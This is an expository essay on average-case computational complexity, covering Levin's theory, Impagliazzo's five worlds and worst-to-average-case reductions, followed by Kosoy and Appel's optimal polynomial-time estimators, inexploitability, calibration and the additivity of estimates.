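A hard-core bit looks random only if efficient algorithms fail to guess it on typical inputs, but NP-completeness, the best-known theory of hard problems, is about the worst inputs. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check. Lance Fortnow's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A list of 300 names is easy to check, but nobody knows a way of finding such a group that is much faster than trying every group. The general version of this problem is *NP-complete*: a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. That would prove P = NP, which was still an open question in December 2026.

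Even if P ≠ NP, an efficient algorithm might guess the answers to an NP-complete problem almost perfectly on random inputs. P ≠ NP implies that every such algorithm makes infinitely many mistakes, but there might be only one for each input size. On random 100-bit inputs, one mistake adds about 10⁻³⁰ to the Brier score.

Some NP-complete problems are easy on typical inputs. One is deciding whether a network has a path that visits every point exactly once. Hirahara (2021), in *Average-Case Hardness of NP from Exponential Worst-Case Hardness Assumptions*, notes that algorithms can solve it in expected linear time on random networks. If a coin flip decides whether each pair of points has a link, nearly every large network has such a path, so a predictor that always answers "yes" is rarely wrong.

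### Choosing a distribution

The distributional problems that Kosoy and Appel use go back to Levin's two-page 1986 paper, *Average Case Complete Problems*. Levin uses a single distribution for inputs of all sizes, while most later work uses a separate distribution D_n for each size n. The choice makes no real difference to the theory.

For some distributions, typical inputs are as hard as the worst ones. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) gives a proof by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x, and give each n-bit string x a probability proportional to 2^(−K(x)). Suppose an efficient algorithm for some solvable problem errs with probability at most 1/n³ under this distribution. If the algorithm errs on some n-bit input, a short program can find the first such input by comparing the algorithm's answers with the correct ones.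 That program needs little more than the log n bits that specify n, so the input has a probability of at least about 1/(n log² n). For large n this is more than 1/n³, which contradicts the assumed error bound. The algorithm therefore errs on only finitely many inputs, and we can correct it by storing the answers to those.

A theory that covered every distribution would thus amount to worst-case complexity. Researchers usually consider only *samplable* distributions, from which an efficient randomized algorithm can draw inputs.

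### What "fast on average" means

The obvious definition is that the expected running time is polynomial. Suppose an algorithm takes n steps on n-bit inputs, except on a fraction 2^(−n) of them, where it takes 2ⁿ steps. If t is its running time, then

$$\mathbb{E}[t]\approx n+2^{-n}\cdot2^{n}=n+1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[t^2]\approx n^2+2^{-n}\cdot2^{2n}=n^2+2^n$$

For n = 100, the algorithm's expected time is about 101 steps. On a simpler kind of machine that squares every running time, it is about 10³⁰ steps. Judged by expected time, the algorithm would count as fast on the first machine and hopelessly slow on the second, even though on both machines it takes at most 10,000 steps for practically every input.

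The median running time is less sensitive to rare inputs, but an algorithm that takes exponential time on 30% of inputs can still have a polynomial median.

Levin's solution is to require that for some ε > 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[t^{\varepsilon}]=O(n)$$

Setting ε = 1/2 in the squared example undoes the squaring and brings the expectation back to n + 1. The algorithm that is slow on 30% of inputs fails for every ε, because 0.3 × 2^(εn) still grows exponentially.

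In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, Impagliazzo (1995) explains the condition as a trade-off between how long an input takes to solve and how rare it is. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the running time t is at least T is at most a constant times n/T^ε. Finding such an input by random sampling therefore takes at least about T^ε/n attempts. Finding a hard input may take less time than solving it, but only by a polynomial factor.

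### Algorithms that give up or make mistakes

A predictor with a deadline has to stop before the slowest computations finish. An *errorless heuristic scheme* is an algorithm that takes an input and a tolerance δ, runs in time polynomial in n/δ, and outputs either the right answer or "don't know". The probability of "don't know" is at most δ. Such a scheme exists exactly when some algorithm meets Levin's condition. We can build the scheme by stopping the algorithm after a suitable number of steps, and build the algorithm by running the scheme with δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on until it gives an answer.

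A plain *heuristic scheme* can give wrong answers on a fraction δ of inputs without warning, so its Brier score is at most δ. With an errorless scheme, we can replace "don't know" with a probability of one half, which gives a Brier score of at most δ/4. In polynomial time, δ can be one over any polynomial, such as 1/n¹⁰⁰, but not negligible.

A scheme has to work for every δ, which is much harder than achieving one fixed error rate. Suppose we encode the halting problem, which no program can solve, in a fraction 1/n² of the inputs and make the answer "no" for all the others. An algorithm that always answers "no" is wrong on at most 1/n² of the inputs. But no scheme can exist, because setting δ below the probability of the least likely input would require it to answer correctly on every input.

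### Problems as hard as any other

In NP-completeness theory, a reduction is an efficient function f that turns each question of one problem into a question of another with the same answer. For average-case problems we also have to watch where f sends the typical questions. It might send all of them to a tiny set on which an otherwise excellent algorithm always fails. Levin's extra condition, *domination*, prevents this. For some polynomial p and every question y of the second problem,

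$$\Pr_{x\sim D_n}[f(x)=y]\;\le\;p(n)\,D'(y)$$

where D′ is the second problem's own distribution at the corresponding size. If p(n) = n² and an algorithm for the second problem fails with probability 1/n⁵, then applying f and running that algorithm fails with probability at most 1/n³. This is enough for algorithms that are nearly always right, though Kosoy and Appel need stricter reductions for their estimators.

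With this condition, Levin found a problem that is *complete*, meaning that if it is easy on average, so is every NP problem with a simple enough distribution. The problem uses square tiles with a letter at each corner. Given a set of legal tiles and a random row of matching legal tiles, the task is to decide whether more legal tiles can complete an n × n square.

Bogdanov and Trevisan prove the same kind of result for *bounded halting*, the problem of deciding whether a checking program M accepts some certificate for an input x within t steps. Every NP problem has this form, but its typical inputs may look nothing like uniformly random strings, so the reduction first compresses them. A good code turns an input of probability 2^(−k) into about k bits, and k random bits match that codeword with probability 2^(−k). The reduction therefore produces each codeword with at most polynomially higher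 probability than random sampling would. It also changes M so that M decompresses the codeword before checking the certificate.

To compute the code, we need the total probability of all inputs up to x in alphabetical order. We can then give each input an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is its probability. Suppose x gets the interval from 0.30 to 0.42, which in binary is from 0.01001... to 0.01101.... Both endpoints begin with 0.01, so the codeword is 01. The numbers that begin with 0.01 in binary run from 0.25 to 0.5. Their midpoint, 0.375, lies only in x's interval, so the codeword identifies x.

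Some samplable distributions don't allow this. The output of a pseudorandom generator is easy to sample, but an efficient compression method would distinguish it from random bits, which no efficient algorithm can do. In 1990 Impagliazzo and Levin proved that complete problems cover these distributions too. If bounded halting is easy on average for uniformly random inputs, then every NP problem is easy on average for every samplable distribution.

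Impagliazzo and Levin's reduction uses a random hash function to scramble x into about k bits, where 2^(−k) is roughly the probability of x. It doesn't replace x with the random bits that the sampler used to produce it. Those bits are uniform, but recovering them might mean inverting a one-way function. Since k is unknown, the reduction tries every value of k. This requires a version of the problem in which the algorithm finds certificates instead of answering yes or no. Ben-David, Chor, Goldreich and Luby had shown that if NP's yes-or-no questions are easy on average, finding certificates is too.

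Complete problems like bounded halting are artificial. The theory has had much less success with natural problems and distributions, such as random 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. Many researchers believe random 3-SAT is hard when the number of conditions is in the right range, but this theory doesn't prove it.

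Ryan O'Donnell proved that if NP contains a mildly hard problem, it also contains a much harder one. If every small circuit errs on at least a 1/p(n) fraction of the length-n inputs to some NP problem, for some polynomial p, then NP also contains a problem on which small circuits are right only slightly more than half the time. Yao's XOR lemma alone doesn't give this result, because it combines several instances by asking whether an odd number of them have the answer yes, and a yes to that question may have no short certificate, as NP requires.

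### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo describes five worlds that fit what we know about NP. In each, Professor Grouse wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss by posing a problem that Gauss can't solve and then showing the class the answer.

In *Algorithmica*, P = NP or something close to it is true, so Gauss can solve any problem whose solution Grouse can check. A bounded predictor could settle every NP question and find proofs in roughly the time it takes to write them down. It could also learn from examples by finding the simplest program that fits them. But it might still have to guess at harder questions. For example, as far as anyone knows, remote digits of pi could stay unpredictable even if P = NP.

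In *Heuristica*, hard NP questions exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day to solve, and a year to find one that takes more than a month. A predictor would almost always be right on questions from any samplable distribution. But the time it needs could still grow quickly if each answer led to a new question. Suppose a question takes twice as long to answer as to find. If the first takes time T to find, the second appears after 3T, the third after 9T and the twentieth after more than a billion T.

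Designing the smallest possible circuit for a task might also remain hard in Heuristica. An algorithm that checks most circuits correctly could fail on the smallest ones, the ones we care about. A circuit that does the task is the smallest possible if *every* smaller circuit fails on *some* input. Questions that alternate "every" and "some" a fixed number of times make up the *polynomial hierarchy*, which includes NP. Impagliazzo asked whether the whole hierarchy must be easy on average if NP is.

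In *Pessiland*, which Impagliazzo considers the worst of his five worlds, some NP problems are hard on average but there are no one-way functions. Grouse can stump Gauss, but doesn't know the answers either. If Grouse could generate hard problems together with their solutions, the function that maps Grouse's random bits to the problem would be one-way, because recovering the bits would reveal the solution.

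A predictor could do surprisingly well in Pessiland by using *universal extrapolation*, which takes the output of a sampling program and finds random bits that could have produced it, with nearly the right probabilities. To predict the rest of a string, the predictor would find many sets of random bits that fit the part it has seen, and run the sampler on each. If the next bit is 1 in 30% of the runs, it should estimate a probability of about 30%. This also works for questions that a sampler produces along with their answers, but not for Pessiland's hard problems, which nobody can sample together with their answers. *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* (2026) states the exact theorem, due to Impagliazzo and Levin, that extrapolation is possible for infinitely many input sizes if and only if one-way functions don't exist.

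*On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) proves that such prediction, called universal extrapolation, is infeasible exactly when it is mildly hard on average to find the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a polynomial time limit.

In *Minicrypt*, one-way functions exist, so Grouse can finally beat Gauss. Grouse picks x, computes f(x) for a one-way function f, and asks Gauss for an input that f maps to that value. Grouse also knows the hard-core bit of x, which a bounded predictor given f(x) can guess hardly better than chance. Minicrypt lacks public-key cryptography, which lets strangers agree on a secret over a public channel.

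*Cryptomania* has public-key cryptography as well. Grouse can share an answer with every pupil except Gauss by talking to them in front of the whole class, and a predictor who heard every word still couldn't guess the answer. Impagliazzo thought in 1995 that this world was closest to ours, because known public-key systems seemed secure. But those systems relied on factoring and similar problems, and the only reason to think those problems were hard was that nobody had found a fast method.

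Quantum cryptography might be possible even without one-way functions. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) therefore asks whether NP could be hard on average in a world where quantum cryptography is impossible too.

### Does worst-case hardness imply average-case hardness?

To rule out Heuristica, someone would have to prove that if NP has hard questions, it has questions that are hard on average. For some individual problems, such a link is easy to prove. One example is reversing modular exponentiation, such as finding the exponent x for which 5^x leaves remainder 11 on division by 23. We choose a random exponent, say 4, and multiply 11 by 5⁴, which gives remainder 21. Because the exponent was random, every nonzero remainder was equally likely. If an algorithm finds that 21 comes from exponent 13, then x = 13 − 4 = 9. Each answer is easy to check, so an algorithm that works for only 1% of remainders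 can solve every case after a few hundred attempts with new random exponents.

*Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (2025) lists other problems with links of this kind, including certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Miklós Ajtai even showed in 1996 that one-way functions exist if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case. But those lattice problems aren't known to be NP-complete.

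The same approach probably can't work for NP-complete problems. Joan Feigenbaum and Fortnow studied reductions that run an average-case algorithm on a set of random instances, all chosen in advance, where the distribution of each instance, taken alone, doesn't depend on the original input. If an NP-complete problem had such a reduction, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a fixed number of alternations, which most complexity theorists doubt. Bogdanov and Trevisan extended the result to instances with any distribution, as long as they are chosen in advance and the reduction works with every algorithm that is right on average, however slow.

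Another barrier concerns *oracles*, imaginary subroutines that instantly answer some fixed kind of question. Most proofs in complexity theory would still work if every algorithm could use the same oracle, whichever oracle that was. Impagliazzo constructed an oracle that makes NP easy on average but leaves it hard in the worst case, so no proof that works with every oracle can rule out Heuristica.

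Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma proved the weaker result that if NP has no efficient randomized worst-case algorithm, then every efficient algorithm errs often on some samplable distribution. But the distribution can be different for each algorithm, so this doesn't give a single distribution that is hard for all of them.

Hirahara got around the barrier for reductions by using the speed of the hypothetical average-case algorithm. Hirahara showed that if the whole polynomial hierarchy is easy on average, then every problem in it has a worst-case algorithm that takes at most 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. If we assume only that NP is easy on average, the same bound holds for NP problems with at most one certificate per input. To get the bound for all of NP, Hirahara needs average-case algorithms whose running time can be estimated efficiently in advance.

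The time limit comes from composing a polynomial with itself. If the average-case algorithm takes n^c steps, k rounds of composition give n^(c^k). Hirahara uses ε log n rounds. When ε is small, c^k is a small power of n, so the total stays below 2^(n/log n).

These results give average-case hardness only if some problem takes longer than that in the worst case. 3-SAT cannot be that problem, because a puzzle with m conditions takes about m log m bits to write down, so trying every assignment takes only 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, where n is the length in bits. Hirahara suggests the problem of finding the smallest circuit of some restricted type for a function given as a full table of values. Later work by Chen, Hirahara and Vafa used other worst-case assumptions, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI's models refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI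 announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

In 2025, Ilango and Lombardi proposed using *obfuscation*, which scrambles a program's code without changing its behaviour, as a general way to get from worst-case to average-case hardness. Their approach uses worst-case assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP.

The strongest version of the hierarchy result would replace 2^(O(n/log n)) with polynomial time. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*, showed in October that this is equivalent to a question about compressing strings. Both sides of the question ask for an algorithm that distinguishes strings with a short program that prints them within t steps from strings that have no such program even with more time. The programs can use randomness and an oracle for problems in the hierarchy. What differs is the amount of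 extra time:

- If the larger limit is a polynomial in t, such as t², an efficient algorithm exists exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average.
- If the larger limit is only t plus a polynomial in the string's length n, an efficient algorithm exists exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case.

For 100-bit strings and t = 1,000,000, the larger limit might be a trillion steps for the wide gap and 1,010,000 for the narrow gap. It is an open question whether an efficient algorithm for the wide gap always gives one for the narrow gap. Goldberg and colleagues constructed an oracle for which it doesn't, so proving that it does would require methods that fail for some oracles. Such a proof would still leave open whether NP alone can be easy on average but hard in the worst case.

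## What is an optimal polynomial-time estimator?

Average-case complexity is about whether an efficient algorithm can answer nearly all of a problem's questions correctly. When none can, a reasoner who has to answer anyway needs to know which guesses are best. Kosoy and Appel start their definition of the best efficient guess from a finite model in which that guess is easy to find.

Suppose someone picks a number x at random from 10 to 99 and shows us only its last digit, m(x). We want to estimate f(x), which is 1 if x is prime and 0 if it isn't. Nine of the numbers end in 1, and five of those are prime (11, 31, 41, 61 and 71), so when we see a 1 we should say 5/9. We should also say 5/9 for a 7 or a 9, 6/9 for a 3, and 0 for any other digit. In general, the right estimate is the *conditional expectation*, the average of f over all the numbers that look the same as x:

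$$P(x)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(x')\mid m(x')=m(x)\right]$$

In the example, P's mean squared error is about 0.096. Ignoring the last digit and always estimating 21/90, the overall share of primes, gives an error of about 0.179. No other function of the last digit does as well as P, because the single estimate with the least squared error for a group of numbers is the group's average.

We can therefore describe P without conditional probability, as the function of m(x) with the least mean squared error. Kosoy and Appel keep this description but replace "function of m(x)" with "function computable in polynomial time". The estimator now gets all of x, and only its computing time is limited.

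### The definition

There is usually no best polynomial-time algorithm. If an algorithm makes mistakes, another one can store the correct answers to all questions up to some size and do better on those. Kosoy and Appel therefore let the estimator do worse than other polynomial-time algorithms by an amount that shrinks to zero as the questions get larger.

Their definition applies to *distributional estimation problems*, which are distributional problems whose answers can be any numbers within fixed limits, not only 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, the answer might be the last digit of x's smallest prime factor. Write D^k for the distribution of inputs of size k and f(x) for the correct answer. An estimator P takes k and x, runs in time polynomial in k, and outputs a fraction within fixed limits. It is *optimal* if, for every algorithm Q that obeys the same resource limits, there is a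 function ε in a chosen class F of vanishing functions such that, for every k,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\left[(P(k,x)-f(x))^2\right]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D^k}\left[(Q(k,x)-f(x))^2\right]+\varepsilon(k)$$

If P or Q flips coins, the averages include the coin flips.

The function ε can differ for each rival Q. A rival that stores the first million answers may beat P by a wide margin on small inputs, so its ε will be large there. But a single ε covers a whole collection of rivals if they use only finitely many programs, all within the same resource limits, and otherwise differ only in their advice. To prove this, we use advice to build one rival that runs the strongest member of the collection at each size. P must also match this combined rival up to some ε, and that ε works for every member.

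For yes-or-no questions, we can read P's outputs as probabilities, with two reservations. An output may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, although replacing it with 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, never increases the error. Also, an output of exactly 1 doesn't guarantee that the answer is yes, because squared error penalises a confident mistake by at most 1. A logarithmic penalty for such a mistake would be infinite, but Kosoy and Appel avoid using one because it causes other difficulties.

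### Setting the resources and the shortfall

The definition has two adjustable parts. One is the number of random bits and advice bits that the algorithms can use; their running time is always polynomial. Kosoy and Appel describe each allowance with a *growth space*, a set of functions of k that are the permitted limits. The set always contains the zero function. It also contains the sum of any two members, so two permitted algorithms can be combined into one. Any function below a member is also a member, and every member is at most some polynomial. The standard choices are no bits, a constant number, a number proportional to log k, and any polynomial number. Kosoy and Appel write Γ for the pair of growth spaces.

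The number of random bits must be quick to compute from k and the advice. Otherwise, an algorithm could get extra information from the number, for example by using an even number of random bits for some values of k and an odd number for others.

Random bits are never more useful than the same number of advice bits. If an algorithm does well on average over its coin flips, at least one sequence of flips does as well as the average, and the advice can contain that sequence. Allowing more advice gives us more candidates for P, but each candidate must then be compared with stronger estimators.

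The other adjustable part is the class F of permitted shortfalls, which Kosoy and Appel call a *fall space*. Its members are bounded, nonnegative functions. The sum of two members is also a member, as is any nonnegative function that never exceeds a member. F must also contain 2^(−h(k)) for some polynomial h, which leaves room for rounding errors. The negligible functions form a fall space, as do the functions that are at most a constant times 1/k. With the second choice, a shortfall of 5/k is acceptable but one of 1/√k is not.

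In some versions the estimator has a second parameter, j, for its computing budget, and its running time is polynomial in both k and j. This idea comes from an earlier forum post, *Optimal predictor schemes*, which used circuits instead of programs and called fall spaces "error spaces". Kosoy and Appel's existence theorems use a fall space for this setting that contains ε if, for some constant M and polynomial p,

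$$\sum_{j=2}^{\infty}\frac{\varepsilon(k,j)}{j\log j}\;\le\;M\log\log p(k)$$

for every k. The weights 1/(j log j) give roughly the same total weight to budgets from 4 to 16, from 16 to 256, from 256 to 65,536, and so on, squaring each time. There are infinitely many of these ranges, so the sum can be finite only if the shortfall is small for most large budgets. A shortfall of 1/log(j + 2) shrinks fast enough to qualify, while 1/log log(j + 2) does not. The condition is about averages, so the shortfall can still be large at isolated budgets, and no particular choice of j for each k is guaranteed to be a good one.

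### Approximation algorithms and heuristics

Kosoy and Appel call their estimators a "Bayesian notion of approximation algorithm". An approximation algorithm, in the usual sense, looks for the best solution to an optimisation problem, such as finding the shortest delivery route. The textbook chapter *8.2. Approximation Algorithms* says such an algorithm has a provable bound on how much worse than optimal its solution may be. A route that is 10% too long is still a valid solution, whereas a yes-or-no question such as "Is this number prime?" has no approximately correct answer. An estimator can instead give a probability, which can be closer to or further from the truth.

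An approximation algorithm's guarantee usually holds for every input and bounds how far its solution can be from the true optimum, whereas an optimal estimator's guarantee is about its average error over random inputs, relative only to other efficient algorithms. An optimal estimator can therefore still have a large error.

A heuristic algorithm in average-case complexity must give the exact answer on most inputs. If it is wrong with negligible probability, it is also an optimal estimator, since no estimator can have an error below zero. Kosoy and Appel call an estimator *perfect* if its mean squared error is negligible, or more generally belongs to F. For yes-or-no questions, perfect estimators and heuristics with negligible error are interchangeable. The mean squared error of an algorithm that outputs only 0 or 1 is the fraction of inputs it gets wrong. Conversely, we can round a perfect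 estimator's outputs to 0 or 1. A rounded output is wrong only if the original was off by at least 1/2, so the fraction of wrong answers is at most four times the mean squared error. Heuristic schemes correspond in the same way to perfect estimators with two parameters.

### Why squared error?

Kosoy and Appel's claim that squared error is the only suitable penalty for estimating arbitrary numbers is too strong. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, describes the whole family of suitable penalties, which Savage identified in 1971. Under mild conditions, the average penalty for an estimate x of an outcome y is lowest at the mean of y exactly when the penalty has the form

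$$\phi(y)-\phi(x)-\phi'(x)(y-x)$$

for some convex function φ. Setting φ(t) = t² gives squared error, but φ(t) = t⁴ also works and gives y⁴ + 3x⁴ − 4x³y. Squared error is special in that it depends only on the difference between x and y.

Absolute error, which gave the wrong forecast for a biased coin the better score, is outside this family. In a simulation of a volatile asset's value over 100,000 days, Gneiting compared a forecaster who always gave the true mean with one who said 0.05 every day. The constant forecast had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, but the true mean had a lower average squared error, 5.07 against 7.61.

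We can also view squared error geometrically by treating functions as vectors and defining the inner product of g and h as the average of g(x)h(x). The mean squared error of P is then the squared distance from P to f, and the best estimator is the permitted function nearest to f. In ordinary space, the line from a point to the nearest point of a plane is perpendicular to the plane. Similarly, *Optimal Linear Interpolation under Differential Information* (2026) notes that the error of a conditional expectation is perpendicular to every function of the data, meaning that their inner product is zero.

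For example, P gives each two-digit number ending in 1 a probability of 5/9 of being prime. This is too low by 4/9 for the five primes and too high by 5/9 for the four composites, so the errors cancel. The same happens for every other last digit, so someone who sees only the last digit can't pick out numbers for which P is too high or too low on average.

### Estimates that nobody can exploit

Kosoy and Appel turn this property into another definition. They consider every efficient algorithm S that receives both x and the estimate P(x) and whose output stays within fixed limits. P meets the definition if, for each such S, there is a function ε in F with

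$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[(P(x)-f(x))\,S(x,P(x))\right]\right|\le\varepsilon(k)$$

In other words, the error P − f is almost uncorrelated with anything an efficient algorithm can compute from x and P(x). Kosoy and Appel write F^♯ for this version and call such estimators *inexploitable*. The condition resembles multicalibration, which comes from research on algorithmic fairness.

The name makes sense if P(x) is the price of a ticket that pays f(x), and S is the number of tickets a trader sells (negative if the trader buys). The trader earns P(x) − f(x) on each ticket sold, so the expression inside the bars is the trader's average profit. If P is inexploitable, no efficient trader makes more than a vanishing profit. The trader needs to be told the price only if P is randomized, since otherwise S could compute it by running a copy of P.

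**An inexploitable estimator is optimal.** This is Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 2.2. For any rival Q, write Q − f as (Q − P) + (P − f) and expand the square:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Q-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(P-f)^2]+\mathbb{E}[(Q-P)^2]-2\,\mathbb{E}[(P-f)(P-Q)]$$

The middle term on the right can't be negative, so Q can beat P by at most 2E[(P − f)(P − Q)]. A trader can compute P − Q from x and P(x). (If Q's outputs are unbounded, cutting them off at the bounds of f can only improve Q.) Since P is inexploitable, 2E[(P − f)(P − Q)] belongs to F, so P is optimal with the same F.

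**An optimal estimator is nearly inexploitable.** This is Theorem 2.1, and here the bound gets weaker. Suppose a trader S, who never trades more than one ticket at a time, makes an average profit c against P. Then P's estimates tend to be too high when S sells, and we can try to correct them with the rival Q = P − tS, where t is a small number. Its error is

$$\mathbb{E}[(P-tS-f)^2]=\mathbb{E}[(P-f)^2]-2tc+t^2\,\mathbb{E}[S^2]$$

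Since S² is at most 1, choosing t = c lowers the error by at least c². For example, a trader with an average profit of 0.1 leads to a rival whose mean squared error is lower by at least 0.01. If P is optimal, the improvement can't exceed ε, so c is at most √ε. If ε is proportional to 1/k, this limit on the average profit is proportional to 1/√k.

This loss is unavoidable. Suppose no efficient algorithm can distinguish the answers from fair coin flips, and P always outputs 1/2 + 1/√k. P's mean squared error is about 1/k higher than if it always output 1/2, so P is still optimal when F allows shortfalls of 1/k. But a trader who sells one ticket on every question makes an average profit of about 1/√k per ticket.

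The best t depends on c, which can change with k in a way that no efficient algorithm can compute. The rival therefore gets t as advice, rounded to plus or minus a power of 1/2. For a correction of about 1/1000, for example, the advice only needs the sign and the exponent 10. The exponent is at most polynomial in k, so a logarithmic number of advice bits is enough.

Neither restriction matters if the permitted shortfalls are the negligible functions, because the square root of a negligible function is negligible and the rival needs no advice. If c were above 1/k^d for infinitely many sizes, a rival that always used t = 1/k^d would beat P at those sizes by at least 1/k^(2d), a non-negligible margin. If c were below −1/k^d instead, a rival using t = −1/k^d would beat P by the same margin.

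The theorem relies on P − tS being efficient whenever P and S are. Many families of predictors lack this property. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to yes-or-no data. The answer is "no" for x below −1 and "yes" for x above 1, and in between the two are equally likely. The best-fitting curve gives systematically wrong probabilities, but the family contains no corrected version of it, because the correct probabilities rise in two steps. The paper also proves a result much like Theorem 2.1 for corrections that depend only on the prediction. If no such correction, within certain smoothness limits, lowers the mean squared error by more than ε, then the error's correlation with any smooth function of the prediction is at most √ε.

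### A question whose best answer is one half

Hard-core bits provide the simplest interesting example of an optimal estimator. Let g be a one-way function that never sends two inputs to the same output, and let b(x) be a hard-core bit of g, which no efficient algorithm can guess from g(x) much better than by a coin flip. Given y = g(x) for a random x, we have to estimate b(x). Since y determines x, our error would be 0 if we had unlimited time.

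An estimator that always says 1/2 is off by exactly 1/2 every time, so its mean squared error is 1/4. Kosoy and Appel's Theorem 2.3 states that this estimator is optimal, with only a negligible shortfall. The proof shows that a better estimator would give us a forbidden guesser. Suppose an efficient Q has a mean squared error of at most 1/4 − δ, where δ is not negligible. We can use Q to guess the bit as follows:

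1. Run Q on y to get an estimate q, and if it is outside the range from 0 to 1, move it to the nearer end.
2. Guess 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise.

If the bit is 1, this guess is wrong with probability 1 − q, and if the bit is 0, with probability q. In both cases the probability is |q − b|. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so

$$\Pr[\text{wrong}]=\mathbb{E}|q-b|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(q-b)^2]}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac14-\delta}\;\le\;\tfrac12-\delta$$

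The guesser is right at least 1/2 + δ of the time, which is impossible for a hard-core bit. For example, an estimator with an error of 0.24 would give a guesser that is right at least 51% of the time. (A real algorithm can produce the probability q only approximately from coin flips, but the rounding error is negligible.)

The guess has to be random. Suppose Q gives exactly the right answer on 40% of the questions and outputs 0.49 on the rest, where the bit is 1. Its mean squared error is about 0.16, well below 1/4. If we rounded its estimates to the nearest whole number, we would be right only 40% of the time. If we instead guessed 1 with probability q, where q is Q's estimate, we would be right about 69% of the time.

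The proof is even shorter using inexploitability. A trader facing the constant price 1/2 sells one ticket when they think the bit is 0 and buys one when they think it is 1. They gain 1/2 when they are right and lose 1/2 when they are wrong, so their average profit is their probability of being right minus 1/2. For a hard-core bit, this is at most negligible. Trading fractions of a ticket does no better, because a random choice between buying and selling one ticket can have the same average. The constant 1/2 is therefore inexploitable, and by Theorem 2.2 it is optimal.

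For any one-to-one one-way function g, Goldreich and Levin's inner-product bit gives a specific problem of this kind, and 1/2 is again an optimal estimate. (The definition of a one-way function in Kosoy and Appel's appendix has a misprint. Its last condition should require the algorithm to find an input that g maps to g(x), not to x.) If g is hard to invert even with a polynomial amount of advice, then 1/2, which needs no advice, is also optimal compared with estimators that use that much advice.

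## Do optimal estimators obey the laws of probability?

The constant one half is an optimal estimate for a hard-core bit, just as it would be for a fair coin. But it isn't obvious that the outputs of a program chosen for its low squared error will behave like probabilities in general. Probabilities match frequencies, add for mutually exclusive events, multiply for independent events and change in a fixed way when we learn something. Kosoy and Appel prove a counterpart of each of these laws that holds on average over random inputs, with errors that shrink as the inputs get larger. Most of the proofs use the trader from the definition of inexploitability, who sees the question and the estimate and bets on the answer.

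### Calibration

Suppose you give each of 60 people in a room a 70% to 80% chance of being married. If you are well calibrated, about 42 to 48 of them are married. For an optimal estimator P, take all the inputs on which P's output lies between a and b, and let α be the share of inputs in this band. If the estimators can use enough advice, then there is a function ε in the class F of permitted shortfalls with

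$$a-\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\mid a\le P(x)\le b\right]\;\le\;b+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}}$$

To see where the square root comes from, suppose P's outputs in the band are too high by c on average. Another estimator can match P outside the band and subtract c from P's outputs inside it. This lowers the mean squared error by c² within the band, and so by αc² overall. Since P is optimal, the improvement is at most ε, so c is at most √(ε/α).

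The table shows how large the average error in a band can be when ε is 0.0001.

| Share of inputs in the band | Largest average error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 percentage point |
| 25% | 2 percentage points |
| 1% | 10 percentage points |
| 0.01% | 100 percentage points |

The last row has no guarantee. If P outputs 1 on one input in 10,000 and the answer is "no" for all of those inputs, its mean squared error rises by only 0.0001, which the definition permits. Calibration is therefore weakest for the outputs that P rarely gives.

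As in the proof of Theorem 2.1, the rival receives the size of the correction as advice. An approximate value is enough, because any correction between c/2 and c achieves at least three quarters of the improvement that c gives. No advice is necessary if the permitted shortfalls are the negligible functions and the band's share of the inputs stays above one over some polynomial.

The theorem that optimal estimators are nearly inexploitable also gives a calibration bound, but a weaker one. A trader who sells one ticket on each input in the band makes an average profit of αc, and the theorem limits this to about √ε, so c is at most about √ε/α. For a band with 1% of the inputs and ε = 0.0001, the limit is 100 percentage points instead of 10.

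The direct argument also works for any other set of inputs that an efficient algorithm can recognise, such as the numbers that end in 7. With enough advice, P also remains optimal if we change the distribution by making inputs more or less common in proportion to weights that an efficient algorithm gives them. The permitted shortfall is then divided by the average weight, so if the algorithm keeps 1% of the inputs and discards the rest, the shortfall can be 100 times as large.

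### Addition

Take a product of two large random primes, and ask for the last digit of the smaller one. If P₁ estimates the probability that this digit is 1, and P₃ the probability that it is 3, then P₁ + P₃ should estimate the probability that it is 1 or 3. Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 3.1 confirms this for inexploitable estimators. The proof takes one line, because a trader's profit against the sum is the sum of the profits against P₁ and P₃:

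$$\mathbb{E}[(P_1+P_3-f_1-f_3)\,S]=\mathbb{E}[(P_1-f_1)\,S]+\mathbb{E}[(P_3-f_3)\,S]$$

Squared errors don't add up in this way, so if we assume only that P₁ and P₃ are optimal, we first have to use the theorem that optimal estimators are nearly inexploitable. The profit it allows against an estimator is about the square root of that estimator's shortfall from optimality. If both shortfalls are 0.0001, the profit against each estimator can be about 0.01, and the profit against their sum about 0.02.

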